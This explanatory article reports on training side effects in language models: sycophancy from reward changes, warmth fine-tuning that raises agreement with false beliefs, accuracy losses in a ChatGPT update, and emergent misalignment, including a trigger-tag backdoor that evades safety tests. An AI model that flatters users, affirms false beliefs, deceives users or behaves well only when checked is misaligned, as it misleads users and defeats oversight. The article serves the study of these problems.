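At a weight of 0.5, a correction still earns 0.1 points more than agreement. At 0.8, agreement earns 0.08 points more, so training starts to favour it. Only the weight has changed, and each reward might look sensible on its own.

OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The model did well on standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released it. The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied on the same kind of approval that had caused the problem.

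OpenAI reported large reductions in sycophancy when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. On prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to under 6%. In a preliminary check of real ChatGPT conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and because GPT-5 is a new model, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the reward.

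### Training models to sound warmer

Companies change many things between releases, which makes it hard to tell whether a friendlier tone itself causes errors. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher isolated the effect of tone. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on real conversations in which a language model had rewritten the assistant's replies to sound warmer.

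The rewriting instructions were to use caring, personal language, reassure users, and acknowledge and validate their feelings. They also required preserving every factual detail and keeping the new replies about as short as the old ones. If the rewriter followed these instructions, rewriting added no falsehoods for the fine-tuned models to learn.

They still became less accurate. The researchers tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The warm models were wrong more often than the originals by an average of about 7.4 percentage points. (The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which describes the larger increases and not the average.)

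The researchers then added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm models and the originals grew to about 12 points. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was about 11 points, and the warm models were around 40% more likely than the originals to agree with it. Users who were both upset and mistaken therefore got the least reliable answers, though they may most need correction.

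Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained some of the models on the same conversations to sound cold. The cold models were about as accurate as the originals, and sometimes more accurate. The warm models also kept most of their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Both results are good evidence that the warm models lost accuracy because of their style and not because of general damage.

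It is less clear why training for warmth reduces accuracy. The replies used in training validated feelings without changing facts, but a model could easily start validating beliefs too, since "It makes sense that you're worried" and "You're right to think so" often appear in the same kind of human conversation. Asking for warmth in the prompt, without the additional training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect, which suggests that models had already learned some of this association.

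The experiment can't show how much accuracy a commercial assistant loses when its developer makes it friendlier, because the researchers used a small set of examples and trained only for tone. A company can reward correct answers at the same time. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and VICE's *OpenAI Updated ChatGPT to a New, Chattier Attitude. Again* described it, on first impressions, as more casual than GPT-5 without seeming sycophantic. GPT-5.1 also performed well in Jain and colleagues' memory experiment, but they did not compare it with GPT-5.

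### The GPT-6 Luna update

A recent update to ChatGPT suggests that removing flattery doesn't always make a model more accurate, even if warmth can make it less so. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model for its free and cheapest plans. According to Tom's Guide, the aim was to make answers more concise and reduce "excessively flattering" language, such as the "Excellent question!" that often opened them. Plus and Pro subscribers get this version only when they run out of messages with their main model.

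For this update, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site lists an addendum to the model's system card, a technical report on how the model performed in tests. Infobae, citing the addendum, reports that the new version makes more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. The size of the increase is uncertain because OpenAI shows the error rates only in a chart, without exact figures. The rates are still lower than those of GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model.

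The addendum does give figures for length and for OpenAI's health tests.

| | 7 October | 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of reply | 3,361 characters | 2,970 characters |
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

HealthBench marks replies against criteria written by doctors, many of which require a particular fact or warning. The main HealthBench score is adjusted for length, so a reply shouldn't lose points just for being brief. But replies that are 12% shorter could still lose points by leaving out some of the required facts or warnings.

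The fall in MentalHealthBench is probably not due to chance. The new version's score has a standard error, a measure of random uncertainty, of about 0.97 points. If the old version's was the same and the two were independent, the drop of 3.05 points would be about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that an update had reduced inadequate replies to people in distress by 65 to 80%. The new result shows that mental health replies can get worse in an update meant to change length and tone. It doesn't show that the earlier gain has disappeared, because the two tests differ.

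The factual errors are harder to explain by length. Suppose a reply contains 25 claims and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99^25 ≈ 22%.

Cutting the reply to 22 claims would lower this to about 20%. So if the new version made fewer claims with the same error rate per claim, the share of replies containing an error should have fallen slightly. One possible explanation is that the new version left out conditions that made its statements true. In the Which? test, for example, Copilot's claim about refunds was false because it was stated generally but applied to only some delays. The update may also have changed how the model searches or reasons. The published scores don't show which explanation is correct.

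The benefit to users is also hard to judge. Infobae cites the specialist site Mixed, which pointed out that OpenAI's release note includes no sample conversations and no comparison of how flattering the two versions are. There are therefore at least some figures for the harms, but none for reduced flattery, the main benefit apart from shorter replies.

### Narrow training with effects in other subjects

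The changes to Luna and to the warm models affected every reply, so some side effects were to be expected. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025; revised version in *Nature*, 2026) showed that training on a single narrow task can also change how a model answers unrelated questions.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what to do when bored. Some answers recommended dangerous acts, and others said that AI should enslave humans.

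On eight questions that the researchers selected, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. On a wider set of questions, the share was about 6%, so 20% is too high an estimate for ordinary conversation. Across the models and tests in the published paper, the share was as high as half.

Two control models help show what caused the change. One was fine-tuned on secure code and did not develop the problem, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. The other was fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a computer security class. This model also hardly ever gave harmful answers, so the difference must have come from the context. In the examples that caused the problem, the assistant repeatedly deceives a user who asked for ordinary help, and the model seems to have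 learned something broader from this than how to write bad code.

The training score measured only how well the model reproduced the example programs, so it could not reflect the change in how the model answered a bored user.

A developer who tests the model on other subjects might still miss such a fault. In a further experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular tag appeared in the prompt. The model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions when the tag was present but seemed normal otherwise, so it would have passed a safety test that didn't include the tag.

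This result means that testing a fine-tuned model only on the task it was trained for is not enough, even when the training data concern nothing else. The case is extreme, since the researchers chose harmful examples on purpose, and it doesn't suggest that fine-tuning a model to sort complaints will make it dangerous.

### Whether further training can repair the harm

These harms may result from particular training methods and not from improvement in general. There is direct evidence that the harm from narrow fine-tuning can be repaired. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took models with the fault that Betley and colleagues had found and fine-tuned them again on harmless examples. A few hundred examples were enough to restore normal behaviour. This repair takes little training, and the only ability the model needs to lose is one nobody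 wants, writing insecure code for people who haven't asked for it. It is harder to find out that a model needs repair, because the developer has to think of a test that reveals the fault.

Reducing ChatGPT's sycophancy displeased some users, who had liked its old manner. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can reduce user satisfaction. Many users complained that GPT-5 seemed cold, and within days the company gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again. It then made GPT-5 warmer and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. If that is right, a developer can make a model somewhat warmer without making it more sycophantic, at least when the developer measures both qualities.

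Shorter and plainer replies don't have to contain more errors either. OpenAI released three updates earlier in 2026 that made ChatGPT or its models more direct and, by its own tests, more accurate:

| Update | Change in style | Reported change in errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March | Shorter, with less "cringe" | About 27% fewer hallucinations with web search, 20% fewer without |
| GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, August | More direct answers to simple questions | 62% (Luna) or 68% (Sol) fewer replies with a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant |
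| GPT-6 Sol, September | Slightly shorter, with less jargon | About half as many mistakes as its predecessor |

The March figures come from SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI measured the August ones on financial, medical and legal questions, and The Decoder notes that nobody has independently verified them. For the September model, OpenAI used real conversations in which users had flagged an error, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026). Such conversations are a good source of hard cases, but they leave out errors that users didn't notice, including false statements users were pleased to hear.

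These updates show that brevity and accuracy can improve together, but they don't rule out that brevity reduces accuracy. Each comparison is between a newer model and an older one, so better knowledge or search could have hidden a loss caused by the shorter style. The two October versions of Luna are a closer comparison because they are only three weeks apart, and the later version made more errors. Free users still had a more accurate model at the end of October than in August, though it was less accurate than the one they had in between.

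The cold controls show that fine-tuning can change a model's tone without the same loss of accuracy, but they don't show how to make a model warm and keep it accurate. A developer could try adding training examples in which the assistant comforts a sad user and still corrects the mistake. To see whether this works, the developer would have to repeat the tests with sad and mistaken users, because the accuracy gap would look much smaller on plain questions.
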